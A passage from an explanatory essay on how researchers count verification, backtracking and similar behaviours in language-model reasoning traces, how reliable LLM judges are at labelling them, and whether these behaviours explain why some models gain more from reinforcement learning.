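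A rate per token also changes with writing style. Pardinas and colleagues found that the number of steps per trace was similar before and after training, but that on correct responses the trained model used about 35% fewer tokens per step. The share of steps that were verification rose by about half. If the 35% held for all responses, verification per token more than doubled, and much of that increase came from terser writing.

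Even the averaging method can change the result. Suppose one trace has 10 checks in 1,000 tokens and another has 10 checks in 9,000. Pooling them, as the formula in the table does, gives 2 checks per 1,000 tokens. Averaging the two traces' separate rates gives about 5.6. Pooling gives long traces more weight, and long traces often come from hard problems.

The table shows how the Countdown trace scores under each method. Each sentence counts as one step, and each word, number or symbol counts as one token, for a total of 58 tokens. The shares of behaviours include only the three shown.

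| Method | Verification | Backtracking | Subgoal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven keywords | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of behaviours | 33% to 60% | 20% to 33% | 20% to 33% |
| Share of steps | 20% | 20% | 0% or 20% |
| Rate per 1,000 tokens | 17 to 52 | 17 | 17 |

The trace contains one clear reversal, but backtracking can make up between a fifth and a third of the behaviours, depending on how many steps the judge counts as verification. Each behaviour's share is a fraction of the same total, so uncertainty about one count affects every share.

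Labelling by step removes some of the uncertainty about verification, but only by ignoring borderline cases. "5 + 3 = 8" is part of the sentence where the model changes course, so it can't get its own label. The opening sentence has to be labelled either subgoal setting or backward chaining. The last sentence is probably the final answer, although a very literal judge might label it "other" because "8 × 4 = 32" already appears at the start of the trace.

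### Schoenfeld's episodes

None of these measures records the order of events, but Schoenfeld's scheme for human problem solvers does. He divided each session into episodes of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, and charted them against time. The charts make it easy to see when his students stubbornly kept to one approach.

Researchers can apply the same six labels to a model's trace, using position in the text instead of time. If they label each sentence, the Countdown trace might go from planning to exploring, verifying, exploring again and finally implementing. If they label each paragraph, the whole trace gets one label, presumably exploring, because it is a single paragraph, and that label doesn't record the failed check. Paragraph labels make more sense for traces of thousands of words, where they show how long the model explored before it settled on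 a plan. Sentence labels are better for seeing what the model did immediately after a check failed.

Two models could have the same totals for verification and backtracking even if only one tends to change course after a failed check. The sequence of labels would show this difference. But the sequence would not include remarks such as "I'm not getting anywhere", which Schoenfeld marked separately, so an annotator would need a seventh label for them.

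### Twenty-eight elements instead of four behaviours

A much larger scheme comes from Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew on cognitive science to compile 28 elements of reasoning in four groups:

- Four invariants are qualities that good reasoning maintains throughout, such as logical coherence.
- Five metacognitive controls select and monitor the reasoning: self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management and evaluation.
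- Seven representations are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause, time or hierarchy.
- Twelve operations act on those representations. They include verification, backtracking, backward chaining, and decomposition and integration.

In this scheme, verification and backtracking are therefore operations rather than metacognitive controls, so counting only those two doesn't measure metacognition. The nearest control is evaluation, which means assessing the quality, efficiency and progress of one's own reasoning and adapting to it. Verification only means checking steps against criteria fixed in advance. For example, "that is not 8" would be verification, while "this approach is taking too long" would be evaluation. Subgoal setting fits both categories, because dividing a problem into parts is an operation but establishing and adjusting goals is a control.

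Kargupta and colleagues labelled stretches of text in 192,000 traces from 18 models, covering text, images and audio, and recorded the location and order of each element. They also labelled 54 traces from people who thought aloud. They mainly found that the elements models use most are often not the ones associated with success. On poorly defined problems, such as open-ended dilemmas, successful traces used a wider variety of elements, but models tended to follow a rigid sequence of steps. The human traces contained more abstraction and conceptual thinking, while the models relied more on working forward from the given facts and listing surface details.

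They then turned the successful patterns into prompts. For a diagnosis problem, for example, the prompt led the model to choose a strategy, then consider the relevant concepts, then organise them by cause. The prompts improved performance on poorly defined problems by up to 66.7% and left it about the same on well-defined ones. They infer that the models had useful abilities but didn't use them spontaneously.

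The prompting result is more informative than the correlations, since an element may be common in successful traces only because it is easier to produce on easier problems. Still, 66.7% is the best case, and because the prompt lays out a whole sequence of steps, we can't tell which element helped. The comparison with people also uses only 54 human traces, which were spoken, whereas the models' traces were written.

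The scheme does show how selective the field has been. Among 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models, Kargupta and colleagues found that 60% considered decomposition but only 16% considered self-awareness (assessing one's own knowledge and abilities). They suggest that researchers concentrate on what is easy to quantify.

### One label, several rubrics

Even when researchers use the same name for a behaviour, their rubrics, the written instructions that tell a judge what to count, can differ. Take a model that writes "25 + 3 = 29. No, 28." It has corrected a slip in its arithmetic, but its plan is the same as before. Whether this is backtracking depends on the wording:

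- Gandhi and colleagues describe backtracking as text that contradicts and replaces earlier steps, which fits. They also define it as a revision of approaches, which doesn't.
- Zhang and colleagues include errors as well as dead ends, but the model must revise its "methods or approaches", so the case is unclear.
- Pardinas and colleagues require the model to abandon a failed line of reasoning and turn to an alternative, so a corrected sum probably doesn't qualify.
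- Kargupta and colleagues include revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning, so it probably does.

A model that often makes and corrects small mistakes would appear to backtrack constantly under a broad rubric and hardly ever under a narrow one. The broad count is also weaker evidence of control, because correcting a sum requires no judgment about strategy.

Verification has similar borderline cases. Suppose the model writes "25 + 3 is 28. Let me add that again: 28." Zhang and colleagues define verification as checking intermediate results or computations, so this counts. Gandhi and colleagues describe it as text that compares an outcome with the criteria for a solution. The example fits that description less well, since the model doesn't compare 28 with anything the puzzle requires. Under Pardinas and colleagues' rule about repeated conclusions, the example is "other".

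The subgoal-setting count depends as much on the other labels in the rubric as on the definition of subgoal setting. Halfway through the Countdown puzzle, a model might write "I have the 8, so now I need to multiply it by 4". Zhang and colleagues have a separate label, summarization, for identifying what is finished and deciding what comes next. Without that label, a judge might well call the sentence subgoal setting. If training made a model write such sentences more often, its subgoal-setting count could rise under a rubric without the summarization label but stay flat under Zhang and colleagues' rubric.

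## How far can an LLM judge's counts be trusted?

Even a precise rubric is useful only if the judge applies it well. To check this, researchers have people label some of the same traces and compare their labels with the judge's. The simplest measure is the percentage of traces on which they agree, but that percentage can be high even for a judge that is mostly guessing.

### Agreement beyond chance

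Suppose two raters read the same 100 traces and decide whether each one contains backtracking. Each rater marks 90 traces, and they agree on 90 of the 100:

| | Rater B: backtracking | Rater B: none |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: backtracking | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: none | 5 | 5 |

An agreement of 90% sounds excellent. But backtracking is so common here that two raters who assigned their labels at random, in the same proportions, would also agree most of the time. Both would say "backtracking" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of traces and "none" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieved:

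κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, at least one rater found no backtracking in 15 traces, but both did in only 5. If each rater had found backtracking in 50 traces and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

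Rare labels cause the same problem. Pradhan and Goley (*Trust, but Don't Verify*, 2026) studied whether language models discount fabricated statistics when they weigh several sources. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the reasoning traces, and one of the researchers labelled 100 traces without seeing Haiku's labels. For the label "questions", which means that the model doubts a source, Haiku and the researcher agreed on 81 traces, but kappa was only 0.46. The researcher found doubt in 24 traces. Haiku found it in 13 of those and in 8 others.

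Another label recorded whether the model noted a conflict of interest. Agreement was 98% and kappa was 0.49, but that kappa depends on very few traces. The human marked three, and the judge marked one of them. If the judge had missed that one too, agreement would still have been 97%, but kappa would have been 0.

### Sixty traces, two people and three judges

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) validated their backtracking counts in unusual detail. They compared how easily weaker models could use the traces of 12 open reasoning models, and counted backtracking because changes of direction can make a trace hard to follow. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each trace and listed the steps where the reasoning model backtracked.

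Two people then labelled 60 traces. Half came from MATH (competition maths problems), a quarter from GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and a quarter from logic puzzles in the LSAT (the US law school admission test). Each person labelled 40, so 20 had labels from both. The table compares the human labels with Gemini's. Rank correlation is 1 if people and Gemini put the traces in the same order, from least backtracking to most.

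| Dataset | Kappa: any backtracking? | Kappa: exact count | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.745 | 0.267 | 0.857 |
| GPQA | 0.800 | 0.552 | 0.916 |
| LSAT | 0.623 | 0.145 | 0.717 |
| All 60 traces | 0.712 | 0.234 | 0.717 |

The judge was fairly good at deciding whether a trace contained backtracking and at ranking traces, but poor at matching the human count. Roytburg and colleagues explain that exact counts are difficult because it is unclear whether four approaches suggested in a row are four backtracks, one or none. For example, a model might write "Maybe factor it. Or substitute. Or try small values. Or look for symmetry." One reader could count every suggestion that replaces an earlier one, another could count the whole passage as a single moment of uncertainty, and a third could count no backtracks because the model never started on any approach.

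The kappa for exact counts is also a harsh measure, because it penalizes 3 against 4 as much as 3 against 30. On the 20 shared traces, the researchers averaged the two human counts, and an average like 2.5 can't match a whole number unless it's rounded.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. The two people's counts had a rank correlation of 0.91 on the shared traces, but the paper gives no kappa between them. If their exact counts also matched only occasionally, the main problem would be the definition, which a better judge wouldn't fix.

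The rank correlations may also overstate the judge's accuracy. Longer traces have more room for backtracking, so anything that grows with length, such as the number of commas, would put the traces in roughly the right order. Comparing the judge with a simple word count would show how much better it does.

Roytburg and colleagues also ran two other Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same prompts on the full set of traces. They then compared each judge with the consensus of the other two:

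- On whether a trace contained any backtracking, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.71.
- On the order of individual traces, the rank correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.83.
- On the order of the 12 models, the rank correlation within each dataset ranged from 0.71 to 0.99.

When all three judges voted on whether backtracking was present, the majority vote ranked the models almost exactly as Gemini 2.5 Flash had alone, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is somewhat inflated because Flash was one of the three judges.

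An LLM judge's counts are best supported for ranking models by how much they backtrack on average. Errors on individual traces partly cancel out over thousands of traces. A consistent bias in the judge, such as always counting a run of suggestions once, also tends to shift every model's average in the same direction. The ranking is most believable when the averages are far apart, and it could still be wrong if one model lists suggestions especially often.

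An LLM judge's exact count for a single trace is not reliable enough to use. Comparing the success rates of traces with five backtracks and traces with four would mostly measure noise. Asking only whether a trace contains any backtracking is safer.

The evidence that the counts can be used to rank models also comes mainly from agreement between judges. Sixty traces are only about five per model, too few to check the ranking against human labels. The three judges come from one developer and use the same prompts, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

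### Keyword lists against judges

In their study of R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues compared keyword searches with an LLM judge for detecting self-reflection in base models. They excluded "wait" and "try again" from their keyword list because these often appeared without any reflection. The remaining 15 expressions included "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again".

Even with this careful list, the counts partly reflected each model's vocabulary. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases like "double-check" and "re-examine". "Re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. A model could therefore seem less reflective only because the list leaves out the phrase it uses most.

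The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was supposed to catch reflection that used none of these words and to ignore keywords that meant nothing. Liu and colleagues show one false positive from each method:

- The keyword search flagged a response about multiples of 23. It contained the words "check again", but only in a description of a procedure, which was to increase a number *k* and test each new value.
- The judge flagged a response to a question about the greatest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. The model began with 496, the largest multiple of 4 in the range, noted that it isn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492, which is.

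Whether the judge made a mistake in the second example depends on which definition one uses. Liu and colleagues say that the response contains no self-reflection, but "496 is not a multiple of 3" compares a candidate with a condition, just as "That is not 8" does in the Countdown trace. By Gandhi and colleagues' definition, it would count as verification, and the move to 492 might count as backtracking.

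Liu and colleagues counted reflection only where both a keyword search and an LLM judge found it, so that each method could filter out the other's false positives. The remaining cases are more credible, but this excludes reflection that contains no keyword, and catching such reflection was one of the reasons for using a judge.

Their summary of the labels also magnifies false positives. They sampled eight responses per question and marked a question as showing self-reflection if at least one response did. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of responses that contain no reflection, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark about 34% of the questions where none of the eight responses contains reflection, since 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

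Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, measured how closely keyword matching agrees with an LLM judge. They wanted to identify the pattern in a model's internal activations that goes with reflection, so they counted a step as reflective if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". To test the keywords, they had another model, Qwen3-32B, label 28,413 steps from traces on grade-school maths problems.

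The LLM judge and the keyword search agreed on 87.3% of steps, but most of these were steps that neither flagged. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.54. The judge confirmed only 65% of the steps that contained a keyword, and the keyword search found only 59% of the steps that the judge marked. The keyword search missed phrases such as "Hold on, is that right?"

Part of this gap arises because the two methods count different units. Yan and colleagues instructed the judge to mark only the first step of each reflective passage, while the keyword search flagged every step with a keyword. If a model writes "wait" in three consecutive steps of one long check, the search counts three reflective steps and the judge counts one, though each count is correct by its own rule.

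The rough labels were still good enough for their purpose. When Yan and colleagues recalculated the internal pattern from the judge's labels, it pointed in much the same direction as before, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means an identical direction. As with rankings of models, errors that would make the count for a single trace useless can have little effect on an average over thousands of steps. But neither Yan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared the two methods with human labels, so their results don't show which method is more accurate.

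### When the rubric contains the keywords

Researchers often use an LLM judge to avoid relying on keywords, but then include the keywords in the judge's prompt. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all 15 expressions from their search as signs of explicit self-reflection. Roytburg and colleagues' prompt lists "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" as signs of backtracking, along with very common words like "But", "However" and "Another".

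If the prompt lists example phrases such as "wait", a judge that follows it closely may do little more than a keyword search. Agreement between its labels and an actual keyword search is then weak evidence that either is accurate. Human validation doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who work from the same list may also mark a passage because it contains "wait".

Yan and colleagues gave their judge a prompt that describes reflection without listing cue words, and about 41% of the steps the judge marked contained none of the four keywords. A judge can evidently respond to more than those words, though it may still rely on other stock phrases, such as "hold on".

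A direct test would be to delete words like "wait" from real checks and reversals in the traces, insert them before ordinary steps, and see whether the judge's labels change. No published test of this kind seems to exist for verification or backtracking.

An easy test of the judge would be to add or remove cue words in a trace without changing the reasoning, then compare the labels. In the Countdown trace, "25 + 3 = 28" could become "Wait, 25 + 3 = 28", which adds a cue word but no check. "Instead, 30 − 25 = 5" could lose "Instead", which removes the cue but keeps the change of course. A judge that responds to the behaviour should give both versions the same labels. If the labels often changed, a model that merely learned to write "wait" more often would appear to check itself more.

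### Long traces, new subjects and different judges

Liu and colleagues warn that their judge was most likely to misclassify long and complex responses. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen responses, and in their data, correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero were about eight times as long as those from its base model. Comparing the two models therefore also compares how the judge handles short and long responses. The judge will understate the effect of training if it misses more behaviors in long responses, and overstate it if longer responses produce more false positives.

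One remedy is to cut the trace into pieces, but then the judge loses context. Yan and colleagues had their judge label four steps at a time and gave it the two preceding steps as context. If a check began three steps before the first of those four, the judge might miss its start and label its continuation as a new check.

A judge that works well on one subject may also do worse on another. Roytburg and colleagues wrote a separate list of signs for each dataset, such as dropping an answer choice and starting again for LSAT puzzles. The judge still agreed with people less on those puzzles than on science questions. Each group had only 15 traces, so this difference could be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to show that the judge works equally well on all subjects.

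Results also depend on the choice of judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest of the three judges in Roytburg and colleagues, but its ranking of individual traces agreed least with the others. Agreement among judges can't show whether it was the least accurate of the three or the most accurate. This makes comparisons between papers especially risky. Four of the studies in the previous section each used a different OpenAI model as the judge, so part of any difference between their results could come from the judges.

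### A check that finds nothing

A faulty check still counts as verification, and faulty checks can be common. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 198 difficult science questions from GPQA and then accept or reject its own answers in a second prompt. It rejected 75 of its wrong answers, but GPT-5-mini examined the reasons and judged that only 19 of these rejections identified the actual mistake. On problems from the AIME maths exam, 30 out of 117 such rejections did.

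In the other cases, GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected the answer but gave a wrong or irrelevant reason. The proportion may differ for checks that a model makes on its own.

A judge could grade the checks instead of just counting them, but this seems harder. In the same study, Liu and colleagues had models decide whether claims about clinical trials followed from the trial reports. An LLM judge then read each trace and scored how thoroughly the model had checked the claim. The judge gave a high score if the model had considered every condition in the claim and a low score if it had stopped at the most obvious one.

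One person scored 50 of the traces independently. The rank correlation with the judge was 0.43 for traces that reached the correct verdict and 0.53 for the others. Both are well below the figures for counting backtracking in Roytburg and colleagues, although the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Most of the scores fell between 75 and 90 out of 100, which makes it difficult for two raters to agree on how to rank the traces.

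### How errors distort a comparison

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it marks 90% of the traces that really contain backtracking. Its specificity is 80%, meaning that it correctly leaves 80% of the other traces unmarked. Backtracking really occurs in 10% of model A's traces and 30% of model B's. This is what the judge would report:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with backtracking | 10% | 30% |
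| Correctly marked | 0.9 × 10% = 9% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% |
| Wrongly marked | 0.2 × 90% = 18% | 0.2 × 70% = 14% |
| Reported rate | 27% | 41% |

Model B backtracks three times as often as model A, but the judge reports a rate only about one and a half times as high. Two thirds of the cases it reports for model A are false positives. In general, the judge's errors multiply the difference between two true rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so a difference of 20 percentage points is reported as 14.

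Kappa would be about 0.40 for model A's traces and 0.63 for model B's, even though the judge has the same error rates on both. A kappa measured on one set of traces therefore doesn't apply to another set where the behaviour is rarer or more common. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for judging a comparison.

In this example the judge ranks the two models correctly because it is equally accurate for both. But suppose model A writes "wait" constantly, which lowers the judge's specificity on its traces to 60%. The judge will then wrongly mark 0.4 × 90% = 36% of model A's traces as backtracking, and the reported rate for model A will be 45%. Model A will appear to backtrack more than model B, although it actually backtracks a third as often. The same error could affect comparisons of a single model before and after training. If training made the model write "wait" more often and changed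 nothing else, the reported rate could rise from 27% to 45%.

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A in the original example, this correctly gives (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.10. In practice, researchers must estimate the error rates from human labels, and small samples give poor estimates. Suppose people found no backtracking in 30 traces, and the judge agreed about 24 of them. The estimated specificity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 91%. If the true specificity were 73%, false positives alone would produce a reported rate of 27%, and model A might not backtrack at all.

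A judge's error rate can also vary within a single study. In the 100 traces that Pradhan and Goley checked, the judge marked doubt in 8 of the 76 traces where the human found none, a false-positive rate of about 11%. But for one model and subject in their main results, the judge marked doubt in only 0.6% of traces, which would be practically impossible at that rate. Its false-positive rate must have been much lower for that group than for the validation sample as a whole, so applying a single correction to every group would be a mistake.

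### Who checks the judge?

The behaviours Gandhi and colleagues studied and their use of an LLM judge have been influential, but their paper doesn't appear to report how well GPT-4o-mini's labels match human ones. The same seems true of the studies by Zeng, Zhang and Pardinas and their colleagues, and of the work on shorter reasoning by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. The counts in these papers may be accurate, but readers have no error rates to judge them by.

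Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took more care with a different set of labels in *BiasTrace*, which studies which patterns in reasoning traces precede answers that reflect social stereotypes. One label, "overthinking", covers repeated doubt and resembles frequent backtracking. The guidelines set its threshold at returning to the same answer options more than three times, a number the researchers chose to make labelling more consistent.

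Two of the researchers labelled 12 traces as a trial. Kappa between them was 0.80 for one label but 0 for "meta reflection", which covers remarks about the purpose or wording of the question. After they refined the guidelines, kappa rose to 1 for most labels and to 0.82 for overthinking. However, they calculated the new values on the same 12 traces, so the improvement does not show that they would agree on new ones.

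They then independently labelled 100 traces, tried several judges and prompts, and chose the model DeepSeek-V3.2. These were its results:

| Label | Agreement with people | Kappa | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 94% | 0.84 | Kept |
| Group assumption | 84% | 0.65 | Kept |
| Overthinking | 83% | 0.64 | Kept |
| Meta reflection | 84% | 0.64 | Kept |
| Bias acknowledgement | 84% | 0.46 | Kept |
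| Outside topical knowledge | 64% | 0.30 | Kept |
| Missing logic | 49% | 0.18 | Dropped |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 | Dropped |

Ramineni and colleagues dropped the two labels with a kappa below 0.3. If they had calculated only percentage agreement, they might have kept the wrong label. Agreement was higher for "unresolved" (77%) than for "outside topical knowledge" (64%), but almost all of the agreement on "unresolved" could be due to chance.

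A cutoff of 0.3 is lenient, and the figures may be slightly optimistic because they include the traces that the researchers used to choose the judge and prompt. The human-labelled traces all came from two Qwen3 models, but Ramineni and colleagues then applied the judge to about 250,000 traces, including some from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. That model's traces averaged only 24 or 86 tokens, depending on the setting, compared with more than 400 for the Qwen3 models. The judge found no overthinking in them, which is plausible for such short texts, but there are no human labels for that model to check this against. Still, readers can see which labels to trust and roughly how much, which isn't possible when a paper reports only the judge's counts.

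### What would make a count defensible?

The studies above suggest several checks for anyone who wants to publish such a count:

- **Define the unit.** The rubric should settle whether a run of four suggestions is one backtrack or several, and whether a repeated check counts again. Worked examples of borderline cases help both people and judges.
- **Have two people label new traces.** The report should give their agreement with each other alongside their agreement with the judge, using the same measures. Otherwise nobody can tell a poor judge from a vague definition.
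- **Sample every group in the comparison.** A study of training needs human labels from before and after it, and from short and long traces. It should report sensitivity and specificity for each group.
- **Edit the cue words.** If adding or removing "wait" changes many labels, the judge is counting words.
- **Repeat the count with a judge from another developer.** A finding that depends on one judge may be a finding about that judge.
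- **Label soundness separately.** For verification, people can record whether the check was correct and whether it would have caught an error.

Human labelling takes the most work. To estimate a specificity of about 80% to within 6 percentage points, researchers need roughly 200 traces per group that don't contain the behaviour. If nearly every trace contains it, they may have to label individual steps instead of whole traces to find enough negative cases.

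## Do these behaviours explain why some models learn more from reinforcement learning?

Gandhi and colleagues gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on the Countdown number puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama only about 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which appeared much more often in Qwen's output than in Llama's even before the training.

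### Why the starting point could matter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions in each training step. If 200 of them contain backtracking, some of those will probably be correct, and training will make backtracking more likely. If only one contains backtracking, training will reinforce backtracking only if that solution is correct.

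The counts fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than either Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times Qwen's size. The larger Llama showed more of the behaviours than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked. Qwen's accuracy began to climb at around step 30 of training, while its responses got longer and it verified and backtracked more. Llama-3.2-3B rarely showed the behaviours at any stage.

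The longer responses alone are weak evidence. Many training programs divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. This encourages models to make their wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues' study of R1-Zero-like training found this flaw in five popular open-source programs, including the library that Gandhi and colleagues built on. Both models trained under the same conditions, so the flaw doesn't obviously explain the gap in accuracy, but it may explain part of the growth in length.

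Qwen and Llama also differ in their pretraining data, among other things, so comparing them can't show that the behaviours caused the gap. To test that, Gandhi and colleagues had to change the behaviours in one model and repeat the training.

### Teaching Llama the behaviours first

They did this by priming, which means briefly fine-tuning a model on examples before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each set of examples by working through 1,200 Countdown puzzles, using only the behaviours the researchers asked for. They used 1,000 of the examples for training and 200 for evaluation. They also made two control sets with no reasoning, and a set in which every solution was wrong.

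| Priming examples | Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Backtracking only | Improved substantially |
| Backtracking plus verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining (three sets) | Improved substantially |
| All four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | Did as well as with correct solutions |
| An empty chain of thought | About 30–35%, like unprimed Llama |
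| Placeholder tokens, as long as the examples with all four behaviours | About 30–35%, like unprimed Llama |

This is good evidence that something in the examples caused Llama to learn more. The placeholder control also rules out the explanation that Llama learned more only because it was trained on longer responses. But placeholders contain no arithmetic, so the control can't show whether Llama needed these behaviours in particular or just examples of sensible working. Equally long examples of plain forward calculation would have been a stricter test.

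The experiment also didn't test verification by itself, because every priming dataset that contained any of the behaviours included backtracking. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. This suggests that verification is useful in Countdown, but we can't tell whether it would be enough without backtracking.

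The most surprising result is that examples with wrong solutions worked as well as examples with correct ones. This suggests that Llama learned how to work through a problem from the examples, and reinforcement learning then taught it to get the answers right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar on other puzzles in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* For most of them, priming a Qwen model on its own failed attempts had much the same effect as priming it on successful ones.

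The working in the examples can be wrong, but it has to be about the problem. Cai and colleagues also shuffled their best backtracking examples so that each question came with the working for a different question. The examples still looked like well-formed backtracking, but reinforcement learning became extremely ineffective. On Countdown, the reward stalled at a negligible level after about 60 to 80 updates.

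### Was it the behaviours or the teacher?

Claude is a much stronger model than Llama, so Llama could have learned other things from Claude's examples, such as which combinations of numbers are worth trying. Two later studies make this explanation less likely, because their examples didn't come from Claude.

Cai and colleagues used a conventional search program to build a tree of possible steps for each puzzle. They then took the path to the solution and inserted a chosen number of wrong turns. At each one, the working enters a bad branch, returns to the last good decision and continues. Examples with no wrong turns contain only the direct solution, which makes them a more meaningful control than placeholder tokens.

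On Countdown, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B reached 37.6% after priming on direct solutions and 63.0% after priming on solutions with one backtrack. The matching Qwen model reached 38.9% and 69.7%. The two models scored similarly after the same priming, as one would expect if the behaviours explain much of the original gap.

However, part of the difference might reflect harm from the direct solutions, since a control model trained to answer directly may do worse than one without that training. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours after priming on an empty chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality maths solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model was more accurate at first than the model without fine-tuning, but it ended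 up less accurate, and it verified and backtracked less. The effect was worse after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100.

Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, used no outside teacher. They had each model attempt a question 64 times and then comment on whether each attempt was right. They kept only the comments with the correct verdict, and used phrases like "Let me reconsider" to join attempts and comments into longer traces that always ended with a correct attempt.

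Models primed this way scored lower than others before reinforcement learning but did better afterwards on harder versions of the task. A model's score before reinforcement learning can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will learn. The primed models also lost less of their ability on unrelated tasks than models given only reinforcement learning. Since the attempts and comments all came from the model itself, the gains can't have come from a stronger teacher's knowledge. But the comments were selected with the help of known answers, so the examples taught accurate checking as well as the habit of checking.

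Two other papers suggest the same. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that base models couldn't backtrack meaningfully in its setting, so the researchers had to teach them to do so before reinforcement learning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) presents theoretical results that agree with earlier evidence that models able to backtrack gain a lot from reinforcement learning.

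### Adding the behaviours to pretraining text

Priming on Countdown puzzles might only prepare a model for Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages in which backtracking and verification are rare. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort the documents into one set that showed the behaviours and another that showed very little of them, then to rewrite each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards.

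The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on either the behaviour-rich text or the other set, then trained it on Countdown as before. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after pretraining on the behaviour-rich text, but only a little after pretraining on the other set. Both sets had the same format and amount of mathematics, so those factors can't explain the difference.

It is less certain that the behaviours themselves made the difference. Qwen-2.5-32B had instructions to include them when it rewrote the rich set, but not when it rewrote the control set. The two sets also came from different documents, and pages on which people retrace their steps may differ from other pages in other ways, such as containing more explanation.

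The measurements are also partly circular. A language model chose the rich documents using prompts with examples of each behaviour, and GPT-4o-mini used the same kind of prompts to count the behaviours after training, so both could have mistaken stock phrases for the behaviours. The accuracy scores don't have this problem, because the training setup scored answers as correct or incorrect. The finding that Llama learned more from the rich text therefore doesn't depend on the judge's counts.

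### How learning can improve without self-monitoring

These experiments suggest that the behaviours help models learn, at least for small models on puzzles like Countdown. They don't show that the models monitor their own thinking, because backtracking could help for a simpler reason.

Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has an independent 10% chance of reaching the target. A model that stops after one attempt succeeds 10% of the time. A model that checks each result against the target and tries again if it is wrong, up to ten attempts in total, succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time. Its individual attempts are no better, and it only has to recognise the target number, which a very simple program can do. Since the reward depends on the final answer, training will favour checking and retrying whether or not the model has any sense of how its reasoning is going.

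This advantage is largest when an answer is easier to check than to find. Sprague and colleagues make the same point about Countdown, where there are many possible answers but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. They note that models don't naturally verify or retry on tasks like multiplication, even though doing so might help. Results from Countdown may therefore overstate how much the behaviours matter elsewhere.

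Researchers have started to test the idea in other areas. *Learning When to Look* (2025) applies it to problems that combine images and text. After a two-stage preparation, its model showed all four behaviours much more often, as counted by GPT-4o-mini, and later did very well on several benchmarks. But the preparation changed more than the behaviours, so we can't tell from the higher counts which change produced the better results.

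### Other families of models

If a model's initial behaviours determined how much it could learn, models that began with more of them should generally gain more. Zeng and colleagues trained a wide enough range of base models on maths problems to examine this. They used GPT-4o to judge what share of responses to a set of olympiad problems contained each behaviour. The table shows these shares for six of the models, along with their average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

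| Model | Behaviours at the start | Change during training | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Rare | No noticeable growth | 5.3% → 18.6% | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fairly rare | Verification and enumeration up 3–4 times | 10.6% → 22.0% | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Fairly rare | Verification and enumeration up 3–4 times | 11.3% → 29.2% | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking near 0% | Both up to about 50% | 27.6% → 49.6% | 22.0 |
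| Qwen-2.5-7B | Common | Little change | 40.3% → 55.2% | 14.9 |
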